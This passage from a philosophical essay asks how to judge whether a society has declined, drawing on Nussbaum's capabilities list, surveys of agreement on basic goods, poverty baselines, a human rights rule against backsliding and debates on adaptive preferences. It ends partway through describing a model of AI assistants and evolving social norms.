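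Stark thinks a possible consensus cannot justify Nussbaum's list, because the fact that people with different doctrines could come to accept a list does not show that each of them has reason to accept it now. She also considers how deep the consensus must go. People might agree on principles alone, on principles and the ideas behind them, or on the method of justification as well. Rawls's version includes the ideas of society and the citizen from which he derives the principles, and Stark argues that the consensus must include the method too. If she is right, people have to agree on the justification of Nussbaum's list, and agreement on the list cannot supply that justification.

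Stark also doubts that Nussbaum's approach includes more people. Someone with a severe cognitive impairment is not a reasonable person in Rawls's sense, so she cannot take part in the consensus. Others could accept the list on her behalf, but Nussbaum rejects this when contract theorists propose it, because it makes her interests depend on someone else's concern for her.

Nussbaum's best defence is that the argument from dignity justifies the list, while the consensus shows only that a society organised around the list could be stable. This lets her count impaired people as equals from the beginning, but a citizen who finds the dignity argument unconvincing has still not been given a reason to accept the list. Stark's objection matters most when someone proposes to act on a finding of decline. A critic who only says that the valley's residents have lost influence just needs them to be able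 to see why the loss counts, and the possibility of agreement goes some way towards showing that they can.

### The premise of equality

Katzer asks whether people who reflected together on a good life would arrive at the liberal items on Nussbaum's list (personal liberties, non-discrimination and democratic participation). Much of the world's literature suggests that they might not. In a story told by the Roman historian Livy, the senator Menenius Agrippa calms the rebellious common people by comparing the state to a body, in which the limbs must serve the belly because it feeds them. Someone who accepts this comparison can think that servants live well in their proper place.

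Existing institutions do not provide the agreement either. Rawls could start from ideas already present in a democracy, but in 2010 the American organisation Freedom House classed 43 states as not free. Nussbaum therefore imagines people meeting without intimidation or hierarchy and reflecting critically on their traditions. Katzer replies that academics come fairly close to these conditions, but some still hold that a group may restrict its members' liberties for the sake of its culture.

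In his view, the discussion leads to liberal principles only because Nussbaum asks the participants to start from human dignity, which people now usually take to mean that all human beings have equal moral status. Non-discrimination follows almost directly from equal status, and a case for democracy soon after. He does not object to this premise, but it means that the liberal items rest on a moral commitment to equality that Nussbaum shares with many other theorists, rather than on a discovery about what every human life needs.

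Katzer finds the capability approach most convincing about needs such as food, housing, education and health care, and he doubts that political control rests on a basic human capability of its own. We can recognise a slave in ancient Rome as fully human even though he had no political control. Political control, which the valley's later residents have lost, is therefore among the goods that depend most on the premise of equality. People of any religion who accept that premise have a reason to count the loss, but those who reject it may think a well-run valley lacks nothing.

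### Who settles the details

Agreement on a general list would still leave people to decide what each item requires. *Public Reason and the Central Human Capabilities* (2025) takes up an ambiguity that the legal philosopher Iris van Domselaar found in Nussbaum's answer. Nussbaum presents the ten capabilities as correct moral principles, justified by philosophical reflection regardless of what people happen to think. But she leaves their specification to public reasoning that aims at an overlapping consensus and favours no comprehensive doctrine. If citizens' agreement settles the specification, they may agree on something that violates the principles. Judging them mistaken requires some further standard, and defending that standard may favour one doctrine over another.

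This gap could appear in the valley. After a civil public debate, the later residents might conclude that sending comments to the authority is effective participation. A critic who says they have misunderstood "effective" needs a standard that does not come from the residents' own agreement.

The 2025 article, by a researcher at the Arctic University of Norway, proposes a way to form the consensus without requiring people to set aside their deepest convictions. Participants may propose any moral principle for the shared set, however substantive. Nobody may add principles of greater weight than anyone else's, and participants must revise or remove any principle that creates a logical contradiction. A principle's weight depends on its place in its own doctrine, and the weightiest principles are the fundamental ones, whose justification does not presuppose any other principle. The proposal assumes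 that anyone who understands a doctrine can identify its fundamental principles without believing in it, just as an atheist can tell that love of God is more basic to Christianity than fasting in Lent.

The rules are fair to the participants because they treat nobody's convictions as inferior, but they are less successful at producing a definite result. Suppose one person holds that abortion is always wrong, another holds that it is sometimes permissible, and each principle is fundamental to its holder. Giving the principles equal weight does not settle which one to give up, and dropping both leaves the set with fewer principles on the issues people disagree about most. Many conflicts also arise between principles that don't contradict each other. "Protect everyone's health" and "give everyone a say over the river" are logically compatible, so both would enter the valley's set, and the residents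 would still have to decide how much of a say is enough.

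## What surveys and consultations show about agreement

People can agree on the *items* of a list, such as health and a say over the river, without agreeing on *thresholds* or on *weights*, meaning how much each item counts against the others. Researchers who have asked people what makes a life good have mostly tested agreement on items, sometimes on weights, and hardly ever on thresholds. Even complete agreement in a survey would not amount to an overlapping consensus, which also depends on people's reasons for agreeing. But such a consensus would be unlikely if people from different backgrounds did not name the same goods.

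### What people name without prompting

In the 1990s the World Bank asked poor people what poverty is like. According to *Poverty Is Powerlessness and Voicelessness*, its researchers used open-ended methods to gather the experiences of over 60,000 people from 60 countries. *Voices of the Poor*, by Narayan, Chambers and colleagues, reports on 1999 fieldwork with over 20,000 people in 23 countries. The researchers found "striking similarities" in people's experiences despite very different political and economic conditions, and powerlessness was a common theme.

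Everyone in the sample was poor, so the similarities may come from a shared situation more than from shared values, and richer people might have named other goods. Pender (2001), a critic writing in the magazine *Spiked*, told readers not to believe that the world's poor value wellbeing over money. Open discussions cannot settle that dispute, because people who mention respect and security as well as income show that they care about all three, but not that they would give up income for the other two.

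For *Concepts and Perceptions of Human Well-being*, Clark (2003) surveyed people in a rural village and an urban township in South Africa. Most of them seemed to share a common vision of development, which was "not fundamentally at odds" with most of the capabilities that Nussbaum and Sen defend. This does not show that they supported all of those capabilities, because someone who asks for a job and a house neither contradicts nor supports Nussbaum's item on other species. In a companion paper, Clark adds that the answers went beyond the philosophers' lists of capabilities and overlapped with theories based on happiness and on resources.

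Wolff and de-Shalit (2007), in *Disadvantage*, interviewed nearly 100 adults in Britain and Israel. They chose people who provide or use welfare services, such as social workers and unemployed people, doctors and patients, and refugees and the staff who help them. Before showing any list, they asked what a person most needs to be able to do or be. Most answers included health, shelter, paid work, education and a sense of belonging. A surprising number of people left out food. Wolff and de-Shalit think they took it for granted, which seems right. If so, open questions can understate agreement.

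*Developing an equality measurement framework* (Burchardt and Vizard, 2009) reports on a consultation in Britain to help a public body monitor equality. Over two rounds, 202 people took part, including teenagers, older people and their carers, disabled people, transgender people and members of several religious and ethnic minorities. Participants began by writing or drawing what someone would need for a really good life in Britain in the 21st century. Burchardt and Vizard thought one group, ten Muslim Pakistani women who spoke little English, might have a distinctive cultural perspective, but the women named much the same things as everyone else: safe streets, health care, good schooling, a decent job, the ability to look after their parents, and a government that listens. The groups were too small to be statistically representative, and all the participants lived in one country.

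Some of the best evidence of agreement concerns sleep, which none of the philosophers' lists mentions. Teenagers, young adults and older people in the British consultation asked for enough sleep without being prompted, and so did some of Wolff and de-Shalit's interviewees.

### What a ready-made list does to the answers

Burchardt and Vizard's participants then looked at a prepared list of ten areas of life. According to *Developing a capability list*, the research team had derived a core list from international human rights law and refined it through public deliberation. Participants endorsed nearly all of it. Parents and children wanted nothing removed, although in the first exercise they had barely mentioned legal security and had not mentioned peaceful assembly or forming civil organisations. Parents questioned the wording of these last two items but welcomed the ideas.

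A list like this overstates agreement in several ways. People can accept one more good thing without having to give up another. They may also accept the same general phrase but understand it differently. The people who edit the list can then remove any remaining disagreement. In the British consultation, older people argued about whether a right to avoid premature death ruled out euthanasia, and the revised list leaves the question open. They also disagreed about multiculturalism, so Burchardt and Vizard kept it in a form that accommodated the objections.

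Sorting the answers into broad areas has a similar effect. All the suggestions from the transgender interviewees fell within the ten areas, but one of those areas, "individual, family and social life", is broad enough to cover many different suggestions.

Prompting can also bring out things people fail to mention because they take them for granted. Participants in Wales said that people in Britain took their legal rights for granted, much as Wolff and de-Shalit's interviewees took food for granted. So counting only what people mention unprompted would be a mistake. The real extent of agreement probably lies somewhere between what they mention unprompted and what they endorse when prompted.

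Wolff and de-Shalit tried to detect empty agreement by adding a decoy to the card they showed interviewees. The card listed Nussbaum's ten items, three of their own (doing good to others, being able to live within the law, and understanding the law), and the decoy, "complete independence", which meant doing exactly as one wishes without relying on anyone's help. Some people rejected the decoy, others replied that everyone depends on others to some extent, and only a small minority liked it. Nobody agreed with everything on the card. The interviewees were evidently thinking about their answers, but a decoy this extreme would not catch someone who politely accepts a reasonable-sounding item. About forty of the interviewees were social work students who wrote their answers after a ninety-minute discussion of the research, so their agreement with the earlier interviewees is weak confirmation.

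The largest exercise, the United Nations' MY World vote, asked people to choose from a fixed list of sixteen issues the six that mattered most to them and their families. According to the United Nations' *We the Peoples* (2014), over seven million people from 194 countries had voted by December 2014, and the results showed that "there is more that unites us than divides us". ODI, a British think tank, explains that the sixteen options came partly from priorities that poor people had expressed in earlier research and polls, and partly from technical and political discussions about future development goals. Voters could suggest a seventeenth issue but could not vote against any of the sixteen, so some of the agreement resulted from the design of the ballot.

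The voters did not represent the world's population either. A large majority were under 30 and lived in countries with a low or medium score on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Only 4% of the votes came from countries with a very high score. The vote eventually drew nearly ten million votes, but Full Fact noted in *Wanted* (2016) that it was still not a representative survey.

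### How much is enough

None of these studies measured agreement on thresholds properly. *Voices of the Poor* reports that having "enough" material goods for a good life does not mean having a lot. This suggests people might agree on a modest material threshold, but it does not specify one or cover goods such as influence. Some of Wolff and de-Shalit's interviewees distinguished the requirements of a barely acceptable life from those of a good one. The interviewers also asked which signs show that someone is doing badly in areas such as housing or health. A sign such as sleeping on the street shows that someone clearly lacks housing, but not how much housing is enough.

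The closest thing to a test came by chance, in Burchardt and Vizard's workshop for parents and children. The children said, without prompting, that not being smacked was important. Some parents thought smacking was acceptable if it left no mark. Both groups wanted children to be safe from violence, but they disagreed about what counted as violence.

### Which goods matter most

When Wolff and de-Shalit asked people to name the most important items, they got long lists. They then asked each person to choose only three from the card, and the choices concentrated on six: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, affiliation, control over one's environment, and senses, imagination and thought. Control over one's environment includes political participation, but its place among the six is weak evidence of how much people value politics, because Wolff and de-Shalit counted other concerns under it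 too. These usually included "housing", by which people meant a home of their own and not just shelter, and some concerns about security and education.

MY World has a different problem, because voters chose the issues that would make the most difference to their lives, and those depend on what they already have. Better health care ranked much lower in countries with very high development than in poorer ones. Support for people who cannot work came eighth globally but thirteenth in the most developed countries. The United Nations suggests that these countries already have good services. If so, their voters may value health as much as anyone but feel secure about it. In the earlier valley example, residents who ran their own schools but had no doctor might have voted for the doctor and left political freedoms off their ballots.

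Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, measured weights more directly. They collected 136 aspects of wellbeing from philosophy, psychology and economics. Then they asked about 4,600 American internet users to choose between pairs of options that differed in a few of these aspects. Because they varied the aspects and the size of the differences at random, they could estimate how much a small improvement in each one was worth to people, which economists call its *marginal utility*. Suppose people are equally willing to take one extra point of health or two extra points of leisure. Health then has twice the weight of leisure. For small changes, the change in a person's wellbeing is roughly

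(weight of aspect 1 × change in aspect 1) + (weight of aspect 2 × change in aspect 2) + …

and so on through the list. For large changes the method can rank only some situations, which is a limitation for anyone who wants to compare dates several decades apart.

Happiness, life satisfaction and health had large weights, but family, security, moral values, a sense of meaning and freedom of choice weighed at least as much. Benjamin and colleagues found some differences between demographic groups and between people of different political orientations, but most of the main results held across these groups. This is the most direct evidence in any of the six studies that people with rival political views weigh goods similarly. However, each result averages many people's choices, so two people in the same group could still weigh health and freedom very differently.

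The choices were also hypothetical, and Benjamin and colleagues call their assumption that such choices reveal people's true preferences "surely wrong", partly because people may pick whatever sounds respectable. They add that hypothetical choices may show the preferences people want to have, without prejudices such as racism. This could be an advantage for judging decline, since an earlier resident might act on her dislike of servants in the hall but be unwilling to defend it.

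### Where agreement is widest and where it thins

The table compares the two sets of interviews and discussions with the MY World ballot.

| Good | Wolff and de-Shalit | Burchardt and Vizard | MY World rank out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | came up unprompted | came up unprompted | 1st |
| Health | came up unprompted | came up unprompted | 2nd |
| Paid work | came up unprompted | came up unprompted, though some wanted freedom not to work | 3rd |
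| Safety from violence | little resistance | came up unprompted | 6th |
| Belonging and relationships | came up unprompted | came up unprompted | not on the ballot |
| Doing good to others | popular once on the card, though a few rejected it | caring for parents came up unprompted | not on the ballot |
| Nature and other species | most thought it minor | one group wanted a place free from pollution | 14th |
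| Influence over government | doubts about politics | wide support, but some would defer to professionals | 4th for honest government, 13th for political freedoms |
| Critical reflection on one's life | suspicion | one group valued reasoning highly | not on the ballot |

Health, education and safety have the widest support. Relationships have as much support wherever researchers gave people a chance to mention them. The United Nations was choosing goals for governments and left relationships off its ballot, so its seven million votes don't measure support for friendship, the only good on all five objective lists.

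Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities doesn't include doing good to others, although emotions and affiliation cover parts of it. Wolff and de-Shalit added it because poor people often describe being unable to give as a hardship. They cite a person in Ghana who said being poor means knowing what is good but not being able to do it. Nussbaum's list does include relationships with other species. One interviewee laughed with embarrassment at this item, but a formerly homeless man said caring for a dog teaches homeless people responsibility, so even a minor item can matter greatly to some people.

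#### Political participation

Many poor people interviewed by Wolff and de-Shalit described complete dependence on others as worse than extreme poverty. But some interviewees said politics could not be essential, since many people have no interest in it. Wolff and de-Shalit answer that the proper comparison is with people who are not *allowed* to take an interest, and they expect this would trouble interviewees much more. They are probably right, because a person can value a capability without using it, but their interviews did not establish this.

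The Bangladeshi men in the British consultation were more willing to give up their say. They agreed that people should be involved in decisions but were unsure who should make the final decision. Some felt that they did not understand politics or technical subjects well enough and that professionals should decide for them. The valley's later residents live under a similar arrangement.

On the MY World ballot, "an honest and responsive government" came fourth and "political freedoms" thirteenth. A government could be honest and respond to complaints without giving anyone a vote, so more people seem to want good government than a say in it. Political freedoms ranked ninth in the least developed countries and sixth in Western Africa, ahead of food and clean water, so they are not a concern only of rich countries.

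Benjamin and colleagues found that political rights had high weights when respondents voted between policies that would affect everyone in the nation, but did not stand out when they chose between options for their own lives. Someone who never attends meetings may still want their country to allow them. Since a claim of social decline is about a whole society, the policy question is more relevant to it, and the replies favour the critic of the later valley. However, they come from one American sample, and people may feel they ought to support political rights.

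#### Independent judgment

Nussbaum gives practical reason a special role among her capabilities, but interviewees were more suspicious of it than of any other item on Wolff and de-Shalit's card. The card described it as critical reflection about planning one's life. Some interviewees wondered how it could be so important when so few people seem able to do it. Another thought the real point was self-determination, which doesn't require critical reflection. Many who rejected complete independence also endorsed autonomy in this more modest sense.

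The Pakistani women in the British consultation raised self-determination only after they saw the prepared list. They then said they wanted to have more control over their spending and to make decisions without asking their husbands or in-laws for permission. Burchardt and Vizard suggest that the list may have prompted this because it emphasises individual freedom. It could have given them the idea or let them voice a complaint they already had. The second explanation is more likely, because the in-laws and unshared housework they mentioned came from their own lives.

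On this evidence, many people want to make their own decisions, but far fewer think they need to examine their lives critically. So an observer who wants agreement on independent judgment should describe it as being able to decide for oneself. An observer using that wording would still count it as a loss if other people took over the residents' decisions, but would not clearly count a decline in how carefully the residents thought about the decisions they still made.

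### Everyone in these studies was a contemporary

All six studies took place between the early 1990s and the mid-2010s, and Burchardt and Vizard's opening exercise specified the 21st century. The overlap between answers from a South African township and a workshop in Cardiff is evidence that the goods do not just reflect local tastes, but not that people in 1900 would have named them or that people in 2100 will. The participants also shared influences that earlier people lacked, such as mass schooling and the language of human rights, which supplied the core of the British list.

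Age differences within the studies offer a partial substitute. Most of Wolff and de-Shalit's interviewees under thirty did not mention living a life of normal length as important, while older ones did. MY World voters aged fifteen or younger chose honest government less often than adults. In Wales, some people thought computers and mobile phones had made the young dependent or even addicted, while others thought these devices had opened up new opportunities. But a single survey cannot show whether people will keep their views as they age. The younger MY World voters, for example, may come to care more about government once they pay taxes.

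To separate the two, researchers would have to ask people of every age the same questions over several decades. The United Nations consulted the public again in 2020, and its *Shaping Our Future Together* (2021) reports that more than 1.5 million people took part. It asked about their hopes and fears for the future and what the organisation should do, so it did not repeat the MY World ballot. Burchardt and Vizard recommend reviewing the British list about every three years. Repeated reviews would show which goods people stop naming, provided that the reviewers keep the old list and continue to ask about everything on it.

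## Whether the baseline drifts as a society changes

A society can keep every item on an agreed list and still come to judge itself more leniently. It may lower the level that counts as enough without changing the wording, or the people who apply the list may get used to a loss and stop seeing it as one. An observer who compares the society at two dates has to guard against both, while allowing that later residents may judge differently because they have learned something.

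### Shoes, shirts and the poverty line

Economists who measure poverty have had to decide whether the poverty line should move as society changes. In York surveys that applied one fixed standard, the share of working-class people in poverty fell from 31 per cent in 1936 to under 3 per cent in 1951. The sociologist Peter Townsend argued that necessities change with society and that, for want of a better rule, the standard should follow average income. Using a line 40 per cent above the basic state benefit, plus rent, he counted one Briton in seven as poor in 1960.

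Sen (1983), in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, thinks the two sides were measuring different things. *Absolute deprivation* means falling below a level that does not depend on what others have, and *relative deprivation* means having much less than others. Sen takes an example from Adam Smith, who observed that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, whereas a day-labourer in eighteenth-century Europe would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. The labourer needs more goods than a Roman did to appear in public without shame, but the need is absolute because he only has to avoid shame, not feel less of it than his neighbours. Sen concludes that poverty is absolute in capabilities but often relative in the commodities people need for them. Someone who has fewer goods than her neighbours can therefore be absolutely deprived of a capability. If most families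 own cars and the buses stop running, a family without a car can no longer get about, though it owns as much as before.

The same reasoning applies to having a say in public decisions. In the early valley, a resident needed a free evening and some confidence to influence the school board. To influence a regional authority, she may need a lawyer, access to its data and allies in other valleys. An observer who checked only whether she still had a free evening and the right to speak would miss her loss of influence.

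Sen's distinction also shows the problem with an entirely relative standard. Suppose five households have monthly incomes of 500, 900, 1,000, 1,400 and 2,000, and the poverty line is 60 per cent of the middle income. The line is 600, so one household is poor. If every income halves, the line falls to 300 and there is still one poor household, although three are below the old line. Sen's historical example is the Dutch famine of 1944–45, when hunger was so widespread that comparing the Dutch with one another would have understated it.

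According to a post on a World Bank blog, the economists Tony Atkinson and François Bourguignon use two poverty lines, one for physical survival and one for social inclusion, and count as poor anyone who falls below either. The post objects to setting the inclusion line at a constant share of average income, because the goods needed for inclusion, such as a linen shirt, cost something even in a very poor country. When average income falls, a line that includes this fixed cost falls by a smaller percentage.

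Sen also rejects setting the poverty line at whatever benefit the state pays. A government would then appear to create poverty by raising the benefit and to reduce poverty by cutting it. The valley's authority would gain a similar advantage if an observer defined participation as whatever procedure the authority offered.

### Standards that depend on the community

The ability to avoid shame remains the same capability even as what people find shameful changes. In an essay on Sen's account of poverty, Peacock asks which community should be the reference group for judging whether someone can appear in public without shame or take part in communal life. He argues that Sen's approach leads to a category of "affluent poor". This could happen if, for instance, a woman has a good income but her friends are all much richer, and she cannot keep up with them without embarrassment. She would lack a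 social capability despite her money.

The choice of community can also hide a loss. A servant in the early valley could appear in public without shame as long as he kept to his place. Judged by his own community's idea of a respectable servant, he lacks nothing. Similarly, "taking part in the life of the community" requires less once the community does less together. The later residents can all take part fully even though they no longer run anything together.

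An observer can keep the baseline from drifting by describing the activity itself, such as "being able to influence the decisions that govern one's schools and water." A baseline of "being able to do what people here normally do" changes when residents stop making those decisions. Describing the activity works less well for self-respect, because a society's customs partly determine what counts as a public insult. The observer can still ask whether the customs treat some residents as inferior, as the rule about the hall did.

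### Lowering the threshold

*The Standard of Living* (Sen 1985) describes a further kind of change, in which the level of a capability that people accept as a minimum may rise as a society grows richer and more of its members reach levels that few reached before. Sen discusses only the upward movement, but the mechanism could also work in reverse. If fewer people can read a budget or argue a case in public, those skills may start to look like accomplishments, and schools may stop treating them as part of an adequate education.

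Nussbaum's approach leaves some room for the baseline to drift. In a passage that *Public Reason and the Central Human Capabilities* quotes, she allows nations to set thresholds differently, "within certain limits", in keeping with their history and traditions. That is reasonable when a poor country and a rich one have to decide how many years of schooling they owe each child. It is riskier when we compare one society at different times, since its history includes whatever it has recently given up. After two generations of rule by the regional authority, leaving decisions to officials would be a tradition of the valley, and people could use that tradition to justify a lower threshold.

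She also wants to protect fundamental entitlements from temporary majorities, for instance by writing them into a constitution. This would stop the winners of a single election from abolishing the right to take part in government. It would protect that right less if most people read "effective participation" more weakly with each generation, because those who interpret the constitution grow up in the same society.

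A relative threshold makes baseline drift worse. If "enough" influence means at least half of what the typical resident has, then everyone has enough when nobody has any. The threshold for a say over institutions should therefore be absolute, such as residents being able to get a decision reconsidered and sometimes changed. Equality between residents is a separate requirement that must also be met, as Nussbaum holds for voting.

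### A legal rule against going backwards

International lawyers have developed a rule that uses both a threshold and an earlier state as reference levels. *General comment No. 3* (1990), from the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, interprets states' obligations under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a treaty covering goods such as food, housing, health and education. Under the treaty, states undertake to realise these rights progressively, within the resources they have.

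The threshold is a *minimum core*, an essential level of each right that every state must try to secure for everyone. A state in which a significant number of people lack essential food, primary health care, basic shelter or the most basic education is presumed to be failing. It can cite a lack of resources as a defence only if it shows that it has made every effort to use all the resources it has to meet these needs as a priority.

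The committee also restricts backward steps, even those that leave people above the minimum. Any deliberately retrogressive measure requires "the most careful consideration", and the state must justify it by reference to all the rights in the treaty and to its full use of available resources. This doctrine, called *non-retrogression*, took up a single sentence in 1990, but Warwick (2019), in *Unwinding retrogression*, counts nine versions in the committee's later work. Some of them add a strong presumption against backward steps and put the burden of proof on the state.

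The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (2016) allows exceptions to this presumption because a backward step may sometimes be unavoidable. Such a step must be necessary and proportionate, meaning that any alternative, including doing nothing, would harm these rights more. It must last only as long as necessary, must not discriminate or fall disproportionately on disadvantaged people, and must leave the minimum core of these rights intact. For social security, the committee also asks whether the people affected took a genuine part in examining the measure.

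This would be a useful model for the valley. The authority would have to explain why it needed to abolish the school board, what else it had considered, and when the board would return. It could not justify the abolition by saying that residents no longer mind. The model does not fully apply, because the treaty covers economic and social rights, while a say in government belongs mainly to the companion covenant on civil and political rights, which obliges states to respect and ensure its rights immediately. But an observer judging decline can use the same procedure without claiming that the authority broke the law.

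Warwick's account of how the doctrine works in practice is less encouraging. He builds on a distinction between backward steps in law and backward steps in people's actual enjoyment of a right. The repeal of a law that guarantees social housing is easy to identify. If the law stays the same while the need for housing grows, people lose just as much, but someone has to collect evidence over years and show that the state is responsible. He describes a 2017 housing case against Spain as easy because there was a lot of evidence and the family had applied for social housing for twelve years without success.

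The word "deliberate" is also ambiguous. It may mean only that the state chose the measure, or that it chose the measure in order to reduce people's rights. Most commentators prefer the second, narrower reading, under which governments can nearly always say that they intended no harm. Warwick's example is British austerity after 2009, which ministers certainly chose and always defended as justified. In the five years after the financial crisis of 2007–08, the committee mentioned the doctrine only nine times in its reports on individual countries.

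A judgment of decline does not need to assign blame, so an observer can drop the requirement of intention, but he still has to choose the earlier level carefully. If residents' influence falls by 2 per cent a year and he compares each year only with the one before, he will record only small changes, even though half the influence will be gone after about 35 years. Comparing with the best level ever reached avoids this, but it makes an exceptional year the standard for every later year. A sensible compromise is to compare with a level that the society sustained for some time, and to publish the choice before measuring.

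The rule also protects only what is on the list. When the valley admitted the servants, their employers lost a privilege that a ban on every kind of backward step would have preserved.

### When people stop minding

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe how adaptive preferences form when people adjust to their limited options without choosing to or noticing it. He distinguishes this from deliberate *character planning*, as when someone trains herself to want less because she thinks a simple life is better. Both people may be equally content with having less, so their present state of mind does not show whose preferences are adaptive.

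In *The Standard of Living*, Sen considers how deprivation affects desire. He writes that defeated people may lack the courage to want what others want with easy confidence. They may be silent because they have lost hope, not because they value what they lack any less. He sees no contradiction in a person saying she still values something but has learned to be happy without it. Her satisfaction, desires and values are three different things, and a survey that measures only satisfaction will miss the other two. The valley's later residents report that they are satisfied, but on reflection they might still say that a vote on the schools is worth having.

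Sen's best-known evidence comes from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only about one widow in forty did. Widows were generally among the most deprived people in Bengal, so they were unlikely to be so much healthier. Nussbaum gives a similar case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but they did not consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy until a government programme told them about nutrition and hygiene.

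An observer with a list can find losses of this kind because he measures the items on it whether or not anyone complains. He first fixes the item and the level, then measures what people can do, and only then asks how they feel about it. A large gap between what people can do and how they feel about it is a reason to suspect adaptation.

The method works best for health, where doctors can check a person's report against weight, illness and death. Political influence has no equivalent of a death rate, but an observer can still count how often residents' objections have changed a decision. Nobody in the valley can remember this happening, so the residents lack influence even though they are content. It does not follow that they are wrong to be content. The women in Andhra Pradesh did not know what their condition was doing to them, whereas the valley's residents may know well that nobody reads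 their comments.

### Could every generation dismiss the next?

Anyone who dislikes a change can use the idea of adaptive preferences. An early resident who thought servants should stay out of the hall could say that her grandchildren have merely got used to a coarser society, and a grandchild could say that the old servants had merely got used to exclusion. If each can dismiss the other's contentment in this way, the idea can't show which of them is right. It also gives the older generation an argument that its successors can never rebut, because the more satisfied they say they are, the more thoroughly they will seem to have adapted.

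The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes makes a version of this objection on behalf of disabled people. Many disabled people say that their lives go well and that they do not wish to be non-disabled. In a 1999 study, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled Americans and found that more than half of those with serious and persistent disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. Non-disabled people often discount such reports as adaptation. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) and *The Minority Body* (2016), Barnes argues that this reasoning is circular, because calling a preference adaptive already assumes that the person has settled for something worse. The label therefore cannot show that disability is worse, and anyone who relies on it has dismissed the people with the most direct evidence.

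She also thinks the reasoning has implausible implications. Members of any minority that faces prejudice have fewer options than others, yet many of them are glad to be who they are. Few people would now say that a gay man who is happy to be gay has merely adapted to having fewer options.

Barnes's objection is compatible with adaptation being real. Independent evidence, rather than a theory about their state of mind, showed that the widows near Calcutta were in poor health. Barnes objects to using contentment to prove a loss. A critic of the later valley must first give reasons for thinking that influence over institutions matters, without mentioning how the residents feel. He can then use adaptation to explain why they do not complain. If the residents reply with reasons of their own, he has to answer those reasons rather than attribute them to adaptation.

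Serene Khader, a philosopher who works on development and feminism, gives a definition that allows for much of this. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she treats a preference as inappropriately adaptive when it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. She formed it under conditions that do not favour her flourishing.
3. We believe she might change it after examining it and after living in better conditions.

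On this definition, not every preference formed under hardship is suspect, since many are good adjustments to a bad situation. Khader also denies that people with adaptive preferences generally lack autonomy. A woman who eats less than her sons may care about her health but have good reason to think that her family will punish her for demanding more. Outsiders who suspect adaptation should therefore talk with the people concerned, and may learn that they have misread the situation.

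Khader's reply limits what the older generation can claim in two ways. The older generation must name a basic good that its successors are missing, so regret about manners or music does not qualify. It must also predict that the successors would change their minds in better conditions, so the claim could turn out to be false. The reply does not wholly avoid Barnes's circle, because people still have to agree on what basic flourishing includes. Khader wants an account general enough for people of different cultures to accept.

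This makes the valley critic's case weaker than he may have expected. Hunger is clearly inconsistent with basic flourishing, but living under a competent regional authority is inconsistent with it only if flourishing includes a share in government, which is exactly what the two generations dispute. The critic may do better to defend a share in government on the basis of equal citizenship, as Rawls does, and leave aside the question of adaptation.

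### Telling adaptation from learning

The critic may still want to know whether the later residents have learned something about committees or have only got used to living without them, and several kinds of evidence are relevant.

One way to tell whether people's preferences have merely adapted to a loss is to restore the lost options and see what they choose. Elster contrasts preferences that people learn from experience with those that merely track what is available. A person who has lived in both the city and the country and settled on the country will keep her preference when a flat in the city becomes available. The fox who calls the grapes sour because he cannot reach them would probably want them again if he could. So the authority could restore the school board and see whether people stand for election. It would have to do this before residents lose the skills to run the board. Otherwise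 they might reject it because they cannot make it work, and an observer would mistake a further effect of the loss for a considered judgment. Khader counts a preference as adaptive only if we would expect it to change under better conditions, which suggests a fairer trial in which residents first receive some training and a budget.

The critic should look for people who have lived under both arrangements and whose testimony goes against their interests or habits, such as a former committee member who says the committee was a waste of time, or a former servant who says she misses arguing in the hall.

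Neither method helps much when the change took a century. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take a different approach in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper on how AI systems and institutions should represent human values. They argue that a ranking of preferences cannot distinguish progress from arbitrary change. Seen only as a ranking, the rejection of slavery is just a shift in what people prefer. They want to distinguish changes that people would endorse on reflection from deterioration or drift under outside pressure or manipulation.

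On one account, which draws on the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, a new value may improve on an old one if it corrects an error or omission in it, or if it is more comprehensive and settles a conflict between older values. For example, honesty and tact can conflict, and respect for the person one is talking to explains when each should come first. People judge the change from the standpoint of the person or community whose values are changing, so they don't need a complete theory of the good.

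Admitting the servants passes the test easily. The old ideal was that neighbours should decide together about the things they share. The servants lived in the valley and depended on the same river, so the early residents could have seen by their own standard that the servants should have been included.

The later residents could try to defend the loss of the school board in the same way, by saying that the old ideal overlooked how a few families dominated the meetings, or how parents with small children could never attend. These are real errors, and an arrangement that corrected them would be an improvement. The regional authority does not correct them, because it ends the families' dominance by giving everyone the same negligible influence, and parents still have no say. A better correction would keep the board, pay its members and provide childcare.

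The test is therefore more useful if the critic asks both what the new value includes that the old one omitted and what it omits that the old one included. Taylor looked for an asymmetry of this kind, in which people who have made a transition can explain the difficulties of their earlier view better than the earlier view could explain theirs. The residents who admitted the servants could explain why their grandparents had found the exclusion natural. If the later residents could explain why their grandparents cared about the school board, by describing what it did for people and how they now get the same thing elsewhere, that would suggest learning, but if they could say only that people used to be odd, that would suggest forgetting.

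Applying this test takes judgment, because a clever advocate can find an omission in almost any value and people can disagree about what counts as an error. Some people will say that the old valley's omission was efficiency. The test then depends on whether efficiency serves something the old residents also cared about, such as clean water, and on how much of it the valley gained. Weighing a gain in one good against a loss in another is a separate problem, which the test does not solve. The test does require each side to name the specific mistake it thinks the other has made, and those claims are easier to check than a general accusation of nostalgia or conditioning.

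### Fitting in with the times

A tempting shortcut is to say that values improve when they suit their circumstances better. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, build a mathematical model on this idea. Each simulated person has a set of values, V, and a personal AI assistant with its own estimate of those values, M. The values that would serve the person best in current conditions are E, which moves over time as the economy and technology change. At each step, the person's values shift a little at random, move towards the average of their neighbours' values, move towards the assistant's estimate, and move towards E as the person learns from experience. The assistant updates its estimate by the rule

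M at the next step = (1 − λ) × M + λ × V

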